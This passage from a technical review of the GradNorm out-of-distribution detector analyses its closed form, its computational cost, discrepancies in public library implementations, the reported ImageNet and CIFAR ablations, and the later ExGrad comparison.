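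| Unfamiliar A | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar B | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The order of the familiar image and A reverses because a confident output is far from the uniform target and close to the predicted class.

Flipping the sign does not turn one score into the other, though. GradNorm accepts B as the most familiar of the three, but B also has the largest predicted-class norm, which makes it look the least familiar. U multiplies both scores, so large features make an image look more familiar under GradNorm and less familiar under the predicted-class loss.

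The predicted-class norm can fail when a familiar image has large features. If the familiar image had features four times as large, h = (8, 0, 4), with the same output, its GradNorm score would rise to 14.4, which would still mark it as familiar. Its predicted-class norm would rise to 3.6, above A's 3.0, and the detector would wrongly rank it as less familiar than A. On the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues tested, familiar images tended to have the larger U. This may partly explain why the predicted-class norm separated images so badly there, since its two factors pushed the score in opposite directions.

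### Descriptions that reverse GradNorm

Some later descriptions of GradNorm are wrong because papers on such scores use several different gradients and two opposite signs. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) describe Huang and colleagues' score as the L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input image, with the predicted class as the label and a larger value meaning a less familiar input. The actual score is the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, with a uniform target, and a larger value means a more familiar input.

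The score they describe is internally consistent. Their main comparison doesn't include GradNorm, so the mistake doesn't affect those results. But a reader who took the sign from this description and the formula from the original paper would rank the inputs in reverse order.

### Why gradients for whole batches are awkward

The computation a weight-gradient score needs depends mainly on how many layers it covers. An all-layer score needs a full backward pass, which computes two gradients at each layer, one for the weights and one to pass to the previous layer. As a rule of thumb, this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Huang and colleagues argue that Lee and AlRegib's all-layer method can become computationally intractable for deeper and larger models. That seems too strong, since every training step already includes a full backward pass.

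The more awkward problem is that a detector needs a separate gradient for every image. Graphics processors are efficient because they process many images at once, in a batch. During training, the framework adds up the losses of the images in the batch, and the backward pass returns the gradient of the sum. An optimiser needs only this gradient, but a detector can't recover the individual norms from it. If a weight's derivative is 3 for one image and −3 for another, the batch gradient is 0 for that weight, although both images have large gradients.

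Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, observed that most software frameworks did not support computing gradients for individual examples in a batch. The simplest workaround is to run the backward pass on one image at a time, but this gives up most of the hardware's parallelism. Newer tools, such as PyTorch's vmap function, can compute the separate gradients together, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. A ResNet-101 has about 45 million weights, so one gradient at four bytes per number takes about 180 megabytes, and a batch of 256 images would need about 46 gigabytes for the gradients alone.

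Goodfellow's report shows how to compute the L2 norms of per-example gradients without storing the gradients themselves. In a fully connected layer, the weight gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. Its squared norm is therefore the product of the two vectors' squared lengths. An ordinary batched backward pass already produces both vectors for every example. This factorisation is the L2 form of GradNorm's U × V. It applies to any fully connected layer and was published six years before GradNorm.

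*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) extends the trick to a whole network by handling one layer at a time. The L2 norm of the full gradient is the L2 norm of the list of layer norms, so at most one layer's gradient has to be in memory at a time. The paper uses the norms for a privacy method that limits each training example's influence, but a detector could use the same procedure. The full L1 norm is simpler to compute because it is the sum of the layer norms.

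The factorisation fails for layers that use the same weights more than once. A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its weight gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position. Suppose the input is 1 at two positions and the output gradient is 1 at the first and −1 at the second. The two contributions cancel, so the weight gradient is 0, although neither the input nor the output gradient is 0 at either position. Transformers have the same problem because they apply the same weights to every token. According to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), the corrected formula for sequences needs memory that grows with the square of the sequence length, and for long enough sequences it is more efficient to build the full gradient.

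*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rochette, Manoel and Tramel, 2019) compared strategies for computing per-example gradients by running a few steps of privacy-preserving training. It also proposed a new strategy, whose advantage depended on the architecture and on how the model was trained. An all-layer score on a residual network needs a method of this kind because nearly every layer is a convolution. The simple formula holds exactly for the final layer, which is fully connected and receives one feature vector per image.

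### What the last-layer score costs

The last layer of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, so its gradient is a matrix of about 2 million numbers. It takes up 8 megabytes per image, or 2.1 gigabytes for a batch of 256. Huang and colleagues call the computation negligible because the backward pass covers only this one layer, but they give no timings.

The closed form makes even that matrix unnecessary. After the forward pass, the detector sums the absolute values of the 2,048 features, does the same for the 1,000 gaps, and multiplies the two sums. Including the softmax, this takes roughly ten thousand arithmetic operations per image, compared with billions for the forward pass. The detector can score a whole batch at once, with no loop and no stored statistics.

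Timings of scores computed from the same quantities suggest that this adds little. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) measured running time on four networks as a multiple of one forward pass. The maximum softmax probability took 1.00 to 1.01 and the energy score 1.00 to 1.05, while the Mahalanobis score ranged from 1.18 on a ResNet-50 to 2.12 on a vision transformer. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) puts the arithmetic overhead of the maximum softmax probability at less than 0.0001% of a ResNet-50 forward pass.

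Among detectors whose running time has been measured, the one most similar to closed-form GradNorm is from Park and colleagues. It computes the curvature of the energy function with respect to h, which also has a closed form at the last layer. On ImageNet, in batches of 256 on an A100 GPU, its running time was comparable to that of a standard forward pass.

Methods that do run a backward pass are slower, though not prohibitively so:

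- *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) projects the gradient of a whole network onto a small number of directions. Scoring one image took almost exactly as long as a single backward pass.
- *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) timed single CIFAR-100 images on a DenseNet. Its full method, which needs a second forward pass, cost three to four times as much as the maximum softmax probability. An approximate version with one forward pass and a partial backward pass nearly halved that.
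- *GradPCA* (2025), which compares gradients with their main directions of variation in the training data, scored over 2,000 CIFAR images per second in batches of 128, including the time to load the data. That is under half a millisecond per image, so a gradient method can be fast if it handles batches well.
- *Grad Detect* (2026) gives a breakdown for a language model with 3 billion parameters. The forward pass took 45 milliseconds, the backward pass 38, and the remaining steps 9, for a total of 92. Using only the last five layers reduced the total to 68. Reading confidence values from the output added just 2 milliseconds to the forward pass.

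These measurements come from different networks and hardware, so they can't be ranked against each other. In these measurements, a full-gradient score takes about two to four times as long as a plain forward pass, while a score read from the last layer takes within a few percent of the forward pass's time.

### How public libraries compute it

Public implementations of GradNorm vary. The Python library detectors is close to the original. It computes the feature vectors for a whole batch without tracking gradients, then runs a separate backward pass through the last layer for each image. This loop is unnecessary, since the closed form would give the same scores for the whole batch at once. The library also uses a target of 1 for every class instead of 1/C, so its scores are C times those in the paper, which doesn't affect the ranking. Another library, documented in scio's *GradNorm*, lets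 the user choose the temperature and the order of the norm, which both default to 1.

A third library, pytorch-ood, has separate detectors called GradNorm and GradNormKL. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, GradNorm implements Lee and AlRegib's *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, not Huang and colleagues' method. It uses the all-ones label, sums the squared L2 norms over all layers unless the user selects some, and treats a large sum as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

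This code applies binary cross-entropy to softmax probabilities instead of the usual separate sigmoid for each logit. With an all-ones label, the loss is then −(log p_1 + … + log p_C), which is C times the cross-entropy with the uniform target. The gradient is therefore C times the one Huang and colleagues use, but the library gives the score the opposite sign. On any dataset, the AUROC of this detector is therefore 100% minus that of an all-layer L2 version of Huang and colleagues' score.

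According to the documentation, the detector tends to perform poorly, with an AUROC of about 50%, when the ID and OOD data are of similar complexity. The explanation given there is that the detector lacks the second network, and a single sum loses the differences between layers that Lee and AlRegib's trained detector could use. The score's sign may be another cause, since the detector ranks inputs in reverse wherever familiar images have the larger uniform-target gradients.

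GradNormKL is the library's version of Huang and colleagues' method. It takes the L1 norm and negates it, because pytorch-ood gives higher scores to unfamiliar inputs. But the loss in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*, which carries a badge marking it as AI-coded, is not the KL divergence. For each class, the code computes the binary cross-entropy between p_c and 1/C:

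−(1/C) × log p_c − (1 − 1/C) × log(1 − p_c)

The first part, summed over the classes, is the paper's loss. The second part adds a penalty on high probabilities. With two classes, this penalty only doubles the gradient. With more than two, the derivative at the logits is no longer p_k − 1/C, the formula given in the documentation.

For the three images of the worked example, and counting only the last layer's weight matrix, the implementations produce these values:

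| Implementation | Familiar | Unfamiliar A | Unfamiliar B | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the paper | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | familiar |
| detectors | 14.4 | 4.0 | 16.0 | familiar |
| pytorch-ood, GradNormKL | −6.8 | −1.3 | −5.1 | unfamiliar |
| pytorch-ood, GradNorm | 38.4 | 1.8 | 28.8 | unfamiliar |

GradNormKL happens to rank all three images correctly here, because its extra penalty gives more weight to confident outputs. The two scores can differ greatly when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the paper's V is 1.998 for an output that puts all its probability on one class and 1.98 for an even split over ten, while GradNormKL gives about 4.0 and 1.98. Results from GradNormKL, whether better or worse, are therefore not results for the published score.

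By default, GradNormKL includes every layer, and the user has to restrict it to the last one. The example in pytorch-ood's *GradNormKL* selects all parameters whose names start with "fc", which includes the biases as well as the weights. The derivative for the bias of class k is the derivative at logit k, without any factor from h, so with the paper's loss, including the biases changes the score from U × V to (U + 1) × V. The three images would then score 4.8, 1.4 and 4.4, which puts the familiar one back in first place. In a network with hundreds or thousands of features, U is normally much larger than 1, so the biases have little effect on the score.

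The example also switches off gradients for the earlier layers to save time. With PyTorch 2.0 or later, however, the code differentiates the loss with respect to every parameter and applies the filter only when it adds up the norms. Restricting the score to the last layer therefore appears to save little or nothing on current versions, because each image still needs a full backward pass.

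## 2021: the gains GradNorm reported and the choices behind them

In Huang and colleagues' main test, on an ImageNet network, GradNorm accepted far fewer OOD images than the baselines they compared it with. They then ran ablations, changing the layer, target, norm, temperature and network size one at a time. The gain depended heavily on the layer and the norm.

### The main test

The network was a ResNetv2-101, a residual network with 101 layers, from BiT-S, a family of image models that Google trained on ImageNet-1k. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. These are the results in percent, with FPR95 for each OOD set:

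| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Generalized ODIN | 66.36 | 62.17 | 66.83 | 67.00 | 65.59 | 83.82 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
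| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

GradNorm's main reported gain was in FPR95, which was 16.33 points lower on average than the energy score's. Its AUROC was 3.57 points higher. A revised version of the paper added a comparison with Generalized ODIN, which retrains the classifier with a different loss, and the new baseline reduced GradNorm's FPR95 lead over the best alternative to 10.89 points. GradNorm had the lowest FPR95 on every OOD set except Textures, where the Mahalanobis score did better. On average, GradNorm still accepted more than half of the OOD images as in-distribution.

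### Stronger baselines

The table leaves out a method that had already done slightly better on FPR95. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, had tested the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis on the same architecture and OOD sets, and the GradNorm table has identical figures for all four. But Huang and Li also reported two stronger methods:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
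|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL matching | 27.36 | 67.52 | 72.61 | 49.70 | 54.30 | 83.82 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 | 90.11 |

KL matching compares an image's softmax output with a typical output for each class and needs no retraining. Its average FPR95 was 0.4 points below GradNorm's, although GradNorm had the higher AUROC and did much better on the two scene datasets. MOS sorts the classes into groups, gives each group an extra "others" category and retrains the last layer. A comparison of post-hoc detectors could exclude MOS because it needs retraining, but the same would apply to Generalized ODIN.

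The Mahalanobis baseline was also unusually weak. Huang and colleagues suggest that its Gaussian model of each class becomes less viable when there are many classes. But *GEN*, a 2023 detector paper, reran the Mahalanobis score on the same BiT architecture with the same 1,000 classes and reported an AUROC of 85.79% on iNaturalist and 97.33% on Textures, compared with 46.33% and 72.10% in the GradNorm table. The number of classes therefore can't be the main problem, and the implementation or its tuning is a likelier cause.

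The rerun also compared two sets of weights for the GradNorm score. Huang and colleagues had released weights with extra fine-tuning, which classified ImageNet less accurately than Google's official weights. On iNaturalist, GradNorm's FPR95 was 49.41% with the fine-tuned weights and 58.34% with the official ones. On Textures, GradNorm did better with the official weights, at 55.72% against 58.74%. With the official weights, GradNorm still had a lower FPR95 than energy, which had 74.93% on iNaturalist and 73.91% on Textures.

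### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Some of the images counted as OOD in these tests show ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets and left out the unclear cases. They found an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Sometimes the label overlaps with an ImageNet class, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an object from an ImageNet class appears in the picture, such as a pole beside a desert road.

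A good detector should accept Places images that contain a known object, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as an error. Suppose a detector accepted 95% of these images and rejected all other Places images. Its FPR95 would be about 57%, close to GradNorm's 60.86%. Real detectors can score lower by missing known objects that are small or in the background, so a lower FPR95 on Places doesn't always mean better detection.

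The contamination can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the affected images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. GradNorm's result on iNaturalist is the easiest to trust because that set of plant images is nearly clean. GradNorm did 14.88 points better than energy there but 22.67 points worse than KL matching.

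### A second ImageNet network, and CIFAR

Huang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. GradNorm had the lowest FPR95 on all four OOD sets, averaging 41.00% against 51.29% for energy. Their average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 88.07% for GradNorm and 87.30% for energy, and energy had the higher AUROC on Places (84.29% against 83.04%). On this network, GradNorm therefore improved on energy mainly at the 95% threshold and differed little from it in the overall ranking of images.

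For the CIFAR tests they trained a ResNet-20, a small residual network, for 100 epochs. The OOD sets were SVHN, crops from LSUN, Places365 and Textures. These are the FPR95 figures in percent, with average AUROC in the last row:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, GradNorm | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 49.80 | 17.76 | 89.03 | 76.77 |
| LSUN crops | 3.86 | 0.23 | 21.90 | 1.12 |
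| Places365 | 46.48 | 57.85 | 82.55 | 88.74 |
| Textures | 58.67 | 37.71 | 88.81 | 57.75 |
| Average FPR95 | 39.70 | 28.39 | 70.57 | 56.10 |
| Average AUROC | 92.59 | 93.12 | 78.01 | 81.72 |

GradNorm had the best averages on both ID sets, but it did clearly worse than energy on Places365. With CIFAR-10 as ID, GradNorm's AUROC there was 85.20% and energy's was 90.55%. With CIFAR-100, GradNorm's was 65.99% and energy's was 72.98%. The maximum softmax probability also had a slightly higher AUROC than GradNorm in both cases.

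GradNorm's gains were on OOD images of house numbers, cropped patches and surface patterns, which look quite unlike CIFAR photographs. The tests didn't use CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, or the reverse, so they didn't measure near-OOD detection. GradNorm did much worse in later tests on larger CIFAR-10 networks.

### Why the last layer did best

GradNorm uses only the last layer's weights because of one ablation on the ImageNet network. Huang and colleagues computed the gradient norm for each of the network's four main blocks, for all parameters together, and for the last layer alone. The figures are averages over the four OOD sets, in percent:

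| Gradient taken from | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 76.41 | 73.52 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 4 | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| All parameters | 81.14 | 69.35 |
| Last layer | 86.31 | 54.70 |

Deeper layers tended to do better. Scores from the first three blocks did worse than the energy score on both measures, but those from block 4 beat it. Using the last layer instead of block 4 cut FPR95 by ten points but raised AUROC by only 1.2 points, so scores from these two layers rank most pairs of images about equally well.

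The early blocks may give weak results because they respond to edges, textures and patches of colour, which all photographs contain. *Catalyst* (2026), which studied activations instead of gradients, found that ID and OOD images overlapped heavily in the first three stages of a ResNet-50 and separated better in the last. The gradient in an early layer depends on that layer's activations and on an error signal that starts at the logits as p − u. If the activations are similar for every photograph, they add little to the error signal. The FPR95 figures fit this explanation, because blocks 1 to 3 scored between 71.73% and 74.34% and the output term V alone scored 73.18%. The AUROCs fit less well, because V reached 81.66%, several points above any of the three blocks.

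Contributions from different positions can cancel in a convolution's weight gradient, which may weaken the signal further. The fully connected last layer has no such cancellation, so larger features always increase its gradient norm unless the output is uniform.

The earlier layers may explain the all-parameter result, even though that gradient includes the last layer's. The L1 norm of the whole gradient is the sum of the layers' norms, and the last layer holds only about 2 million of the network's 45 million weights. Unless its gradient entries are much larger than the others, the earlier layers determine most of the total. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that gradient norms in generative models differed by orders of magnitude between layers, so a norm over all parameters mostly reflected the few layers with the largest values. Huang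 and colleagues don't give the size of each block's gradient, so we don't know which blocks dominated their sum.

The ablation is evidence against taking a single norm over the whole network's gradients, but the early layers may still hold useful information. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports strong results from whole-network gradients when the detector keeps their main directions instead of only their norm.

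Late layers also work well for other gradient scores. *GradOrth* (2023), which projects gradients instead of taking their norm, tested a ResNet and a MobileNet and found that the last layer was better than an average over all layers in most cases. In language models, *Grad Detect* kept 98–99% of its accuracy at spotting false answers when it used only the last five layers. Huang and colleagues write that the last layer will "always" give the best performance, but six settings on one network are not enough to establish that.

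### What each factor contributes

Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm's two factors, the feature term U and the output term V, as scores of their own. These are the FPR95 figures in percent, again with average AUROC in the last row:

| OOD set | U alone | V alone | U × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 77.84 | 66.14 | 50.03 |
| SUN | 61.90 | 69.49 | 46.48 |
| Places | 76.42 | 75.95 | 60.86 |
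| Textures | 67.84 | 81.13 | 61.42 |
| Average FPR95 | 71.00 | 73.18 | 54.70 |
| Average AUROC | 74.65 | 81.66 | 86.31 |

Neither factor alone did much better than the baselines, but their product had an average FPR95 more than 16 points lower than either factor's, so they must make partly different mistakes. With 1,000 classes, V mainly lowers the scores of images with very diffuse outputs, and U determines how the rest are ranked.

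The product doesn't always rank images better than V alone, though. *GEN* repeated this ablation with the official weights and two other OOD sets. On OpenImage-O, which contains photographs that human labellers judged to be outside the ImageNet classes, U had an AUROC of 53.97%, only slightly above chance. V alone reached 82.51%, and multiplying it by U lowered this to 70.68%. On ImageNet-O, which contains images that come from classes outside ImageNet-1k and that another classifier had labelled with high confidence, the AUROC fell from 65.64% for V to 53.73% for the product. But the product had a slightly lower, and so better, FPR95 on both sets.

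Huang and colleagues also used the KL divergence itself as the score and found that GradNorm did significantly better. They take this as evidence that the gradient space is superior to the output space. The factorization suggests a narrower explanation, which is that GradNorm also includes the size of the features. Feature size happened to be informative on this network, and a detector can compute it directly from the forward pass.

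### The uniform target against the predicted class

The feature term, U, also accounts for much of the gap in detection performance between the uniform target and the predicted class. The predicted-class norm is 2(1 − p_max) × U, so without U it would rank images exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. On SUN, the FPR95 was 79.98% for the maximum softmax probability and about 95% for the predicted-class norm, so multiplying by U worsened FPR95 by about 15 points.

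With the uniform target, multiplying by the feature norm U lowered FPR95 from 69.49% to 46.48% on the same images. Familiar images tended to have larger features, which helps GradNorm but hurts the predicted-class norm.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the uniform target uses all the labels. That may explain part of it, since V alone did about 10 points better on SUN than the maximum softmax probability. But the opposite effects of U account for most of the total gap of 48.35 points.

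### The choice of norm

Huang and colleagues tried ten norms on the last-layer gradient. They included exponents below 1, which give small entries more influence than the L1 norm does. These are the FPR95 figures for six of them, in percent:

| Norm | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.3 | 60.30 | 48.53 | 64.10 | 53.21 | 56.54 |
| L0.5 | 65.28 | 51.98 | 67.39 | 41.54 | 56.55 |
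| L0.8 | 66.25 | 54.52 | 69.01 | 33.40 | 55.80 |
| L1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| L2 | 65.88 | 76.09 | 80.14 | 85.20 | 76.83 |
| L∞ | 76.42 | 84.41 | 85.01 | 88.40 | 83.56 |

Huang and colleagues reported that the L1 norm had the best average and beat every higher exponent on all four sets. On Textures, however, L0.8 did better than L1, with an FPR95 of 33.40% against 61.42% and an AUROC of 92.07% against 81.07%. L1 did better on the other three sets, so the two averages are close despite large differences in both directions on individual sets.

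Switching from L1 to L2 worsened results by 22 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 captures information equally from all dimensions, while higher exponents favour the largest entries. In the extreme case, the L∞ norm, the output term is in practice p_max − 1/C, which ranks images exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. The L∞ score therefore amounts to that baseline multiplied by the largest feature. It did worse than the baseline on all four sets, with an average FPR95 of 83.56% against 76.96%, so multiplying by the largest feature hurt detection here, although multiplying by the sum of all the features helped.

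An exponent below 1, such as 0.8, can also make the output term larger for a moderately unsure output than for a confident one. With 1,000 classes and L0.8, the term is 7.4 when one class has all the probability and 9.2 when 100 classes share it equally. Under L1, the confident output has the larger value, 1.998 compared with 1.800. This difference may explain why L0.8 did so much worse than L1 on iNaturalist, where V was clearly the better of the two factors. The large gain on Textures is harder to explain because the exponent also changes the feature term. A test with different exponents for the features and the output would have separated the two effects.

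### The two temperature limits

Huang and colleagues tried 15 values of the temperature T, from 0.0625 to 1,024. The FPR95 percentages for six of them appear below, with the feature term for comparison.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 |
| T = 0.0625 | 77.70 | 61.87 | 76.42 | 67.80 | 70.95 |
| T = 0.5 | 70.80 | 58.83 | 72.95 | 65.30 | 66.97 |
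| T = 1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| T = 2 | 58.06 | 41.03 | 55.71 | 65.94 | 55.19 |
| T = 8 | 77.47 | 52.85 | 66.76 | 73.62 | 67.68 |
| T = 1,024 | 80.85 | 57.05 | 70.41 | 75.16 | 70.87 |

At a low temperature, V should be nearly the same for every image, so U should determine the ranking. Consistent with this, the FPR95 at T = 0.0625 is within 0.14 points of the FPR95 for U alone on each set.

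At a high temperature all the scaled logits are close to zero, where exp(x) is approximately 1 + x. If f̄ is the mean logit, the softmax is then

p_k ≈ 1/C + (f_k − f̄)/(C × T)

and the output term becomes

V ≈ (|f_1 − f̄| + … + |f_C − f̄|)/(C × T)

This is the mean absolute deviation of the logits, divided by T. With logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 1 and the mean absolute deviation is 1.5, so at T = 100 the formula gives V ≈ 0.015, close to the exact value of 0.0152. The common factor 1/T doesn't affect the order, so as T grows, the ranking approaches that of U times the spread of the logits. In the full results, the average FPR95 changes only from 70.71% at T = 128 to 70.87% at T = 1,024.

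The spread of the logits works less well with U than V does at T = 1, perhaps because the logits grow with the features, so their spread partly repeats U. The high-temperature score did 6 points better than U alone on Places and 7 points worse on Textures, so their nearly equal averages are a coincidence.

A temperature of T = 1 had the best average, but T = 2 was only half a point behind and did better on both scene datasets. Since T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged, this choice depends little on tuning.

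### Larger networks

For the last ablation, Huang and colleagues used five BiT-S models of different sizes. In a name such as 101x3, the first number is the depth in layers and the second multiplies the width. The figures are averages over the four OOD sets, in percent:

| Model | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50x1 | 84.17 | 56.91 |
| 101x1 | 84.63 | 55.84 |
| 50x3 | 81.89 | 61.74 |
| 152x2 | 81.33 | 61.76 |
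| 101x3 | 78.89 | 66.20 |

The 101x1 model has the same architecture as the network in the main test, where GradNorm's FPR95 was 54.70%. The difference of about one point between the two results probably comes from the weights, because this ablation used Google's models directly.

All three wider models did worse than the two standard-width models. Greater depth helped slightly at standard width but hurt at triple width. Huang and colleagues conclude that overparameterization can make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart.

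Huang and Li used the same five architectures as feature extractors, and detection with MOS improved overall as the models grew, so larger networks don't make OOD detection harder in general. GradNorm itself must be poorly suited to the wider networks. Width increases the number of features that U adds up, which makes the feature term a plausible cause, but the ablation doesn't report U and V separately for each model.

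All five networks belong to one family and DenseNet-121 belongs to another, so the ImageNet evidence from 2021 covers two families of convolutional networks and no vision transformers.

### Settings compared on the test data

Huang and colleagues compared the layers and norms on the same four OOD sets they used for the main result, which tends to overstate the advantage of the winning combination. If they had used the gradient of all parameters, GradNorm's lead over the energy score would have shrunk from 16.33 points to 1.68. If they had used the L2 norm on the last layer, GradNorm would have been 5.80 points behind energy and level with the maximum softmax probability.

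The GradNorm paper calls the method hyperparameter-free, which is true for someone who adopts the published settings. A user with a different network can be less sure that the last layer and the L1 norm are still the right choices, and can't check this without OOD examples.

The DenseNet result gives some independent support because it comes from another network, though on the same OOD images. The CIFAR tests are a stronger check because they also used different training data and added SVHN and LSUN. GradNorm also led on those two sets, but not on Places365.

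## 2022: ExGrad and scores that need no gradient

GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by the distance of the output from uniform, and a detector can compute both from the forward pass. In 2022, Igoe and colleagues examined whether the gradient contributes anything. They introduced a second gradient score, ExGrad, compared it with GradNorm and several variants, and found that scores without a gradient did as well or better.

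### ExGrad and its last-layer form

ExGrad takes the norm of the gradient of log p_c for each class c and averages the norms, weighting each class by the probability the network gives it:

ExGrad = p_1 × ‖∇ log p_1‖ + … + p_C × ‖∇ log p_C‖

GradNorm instead weights all classes equally and averages the gradients before taking the norm.

For the last layer and the L1 norm, ExGrad has a short closed form. The norm for label c is 2(1 − p_c) × U, as in the predicted-class score, and averaging over labels gives

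ExGrad = 2 × U × (p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_C(1 − p_C))

Each p_k(1 − p_k) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p_k. The sum equals 1 − (p_1² + … + p_C²). It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 − 1/C when all C classes are equally likely, so it rises with uncertainty, whereas GradNorm's output term V falls. A large ExGrad score therefore suggests an unfamiliar input.

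The trouble is the feature term. Familiar images usually have larger features, at least on the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues tested. On an unfamiliar image, ExGrad's output term then goes up while U goes down, and the two can cancel. Here are the three images from the earlier worked example, plus a fourth with A's output and smaller features:

| Image | U | ExGrad's output term | ExGrad (large = unfamiliar) | GradNorm (large = familiar) |
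|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 0.27 | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Unfamiliar A | 2.5 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar B | 10 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| A with smaller features | 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Unlike GradNorm, ExGrad gets image B right. But it ranks the fourth image as more familiar than the familiar image, because the fourth image's features are only a third as large, which outweighs its output term being 2.6 times as large. The predicted-class norm has the same weakness.

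### The small-scale comparison

Igoe and colleagues took ready-trained networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 from an open-source library. Each dataset served as ID data with the other two as OOD data, which gives six pairs. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| ExGrad with the squared L2 norm | 91.9 | 92.1 |
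| L1 norm averaged equally over all labels | 85.0 | 82.5 |

GradNorm's output term alone reached 93.5%, ExGrad's output term 93.3% and the maximum softmax probability 93.2%, all higher than any of the gradient scores. Their lead over ExGrad itself was under one point, and results varied much more than that from pair to pair, so the difference is too small to call the output terms better detectors. The table does show that the backward pass did not improve detection on average.

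In the last layer, averaging the norms equally over all labels gives the feature term times a constant, so the 85.0% in the last row of the table is the result for feature size alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, feature size scored 99.5% and ExGrad's output term scored 94.4%, but ExGrad, which multiplies the two, scored only 91.9%. GradNorm, whose two factors change in the same direction between ID and OOD inputs, scored 99.5%. These results are consistent with ExGrad's two factors cancelling each other.

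The effect of including the whole network also varied by dataset pair. GradNorm's average fell from 90.6% to 89.2% because of the MNIST network, where including the earlier layers lowered the result by six points against SVHN and eight against CIFAR-10. On three of the other four pairs, the whole-network version did better than the last layer. With CIFAR-10 as ID and MNIST as OOD, it scored 94.3%, compared with 91.3% for the last layer and 92.8% for V alone.

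Another score in the comparison averages the gradients of log p_c under the network's own probabilities and then takes the norm. Since p_c × ∇ log p_c equals ∇p_c and the probabilities add up to 1, the average is exactly zero for every input and every layer, so the score cannot distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Yet the reported AUROCs are 72.5% for the whole network and 74.1% for the last layer, so the experiment must have measured either rounding error or something other than the stated formula.

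### Feature size times confidence on ImageNet

For the larger test, Igoe and colleagues used the same ResNetv2-101 architecture and four OOD sets as the GradNorm paper. They took four output terms and multiplied each by U. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

| Output term | Alone | Multiplied by U |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
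| ExGrad's output term | 79.9 | 69.4 (ExGrad) |

Multiplying by U improved results for the first three terms but lowered ExGrad's by more than ten points. ExGrad did worse on every OOD set, most of all on SUN, where it fell from 79.0% to 66.6%. Igoe and colleagues say the reason is unclear and suggest that the sum of variances may behave differently with many classes. Cancellation seems a simpler explanation, but this is an inference from the formula that they did not test.

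They did try flipping ExGrad's output term so that it pointed the same way as U. If cancellation were the whole problem, the product of U and the flipped term should have done well. It reached only 74.8%, below the output term alone. But the figures look suspiciously like those for U by itself:

| OOD set | U × flipped term | U alone, from Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 74.8 | 74.3 |
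| SUN | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Places | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Textures | 72.9 | 72.8 |

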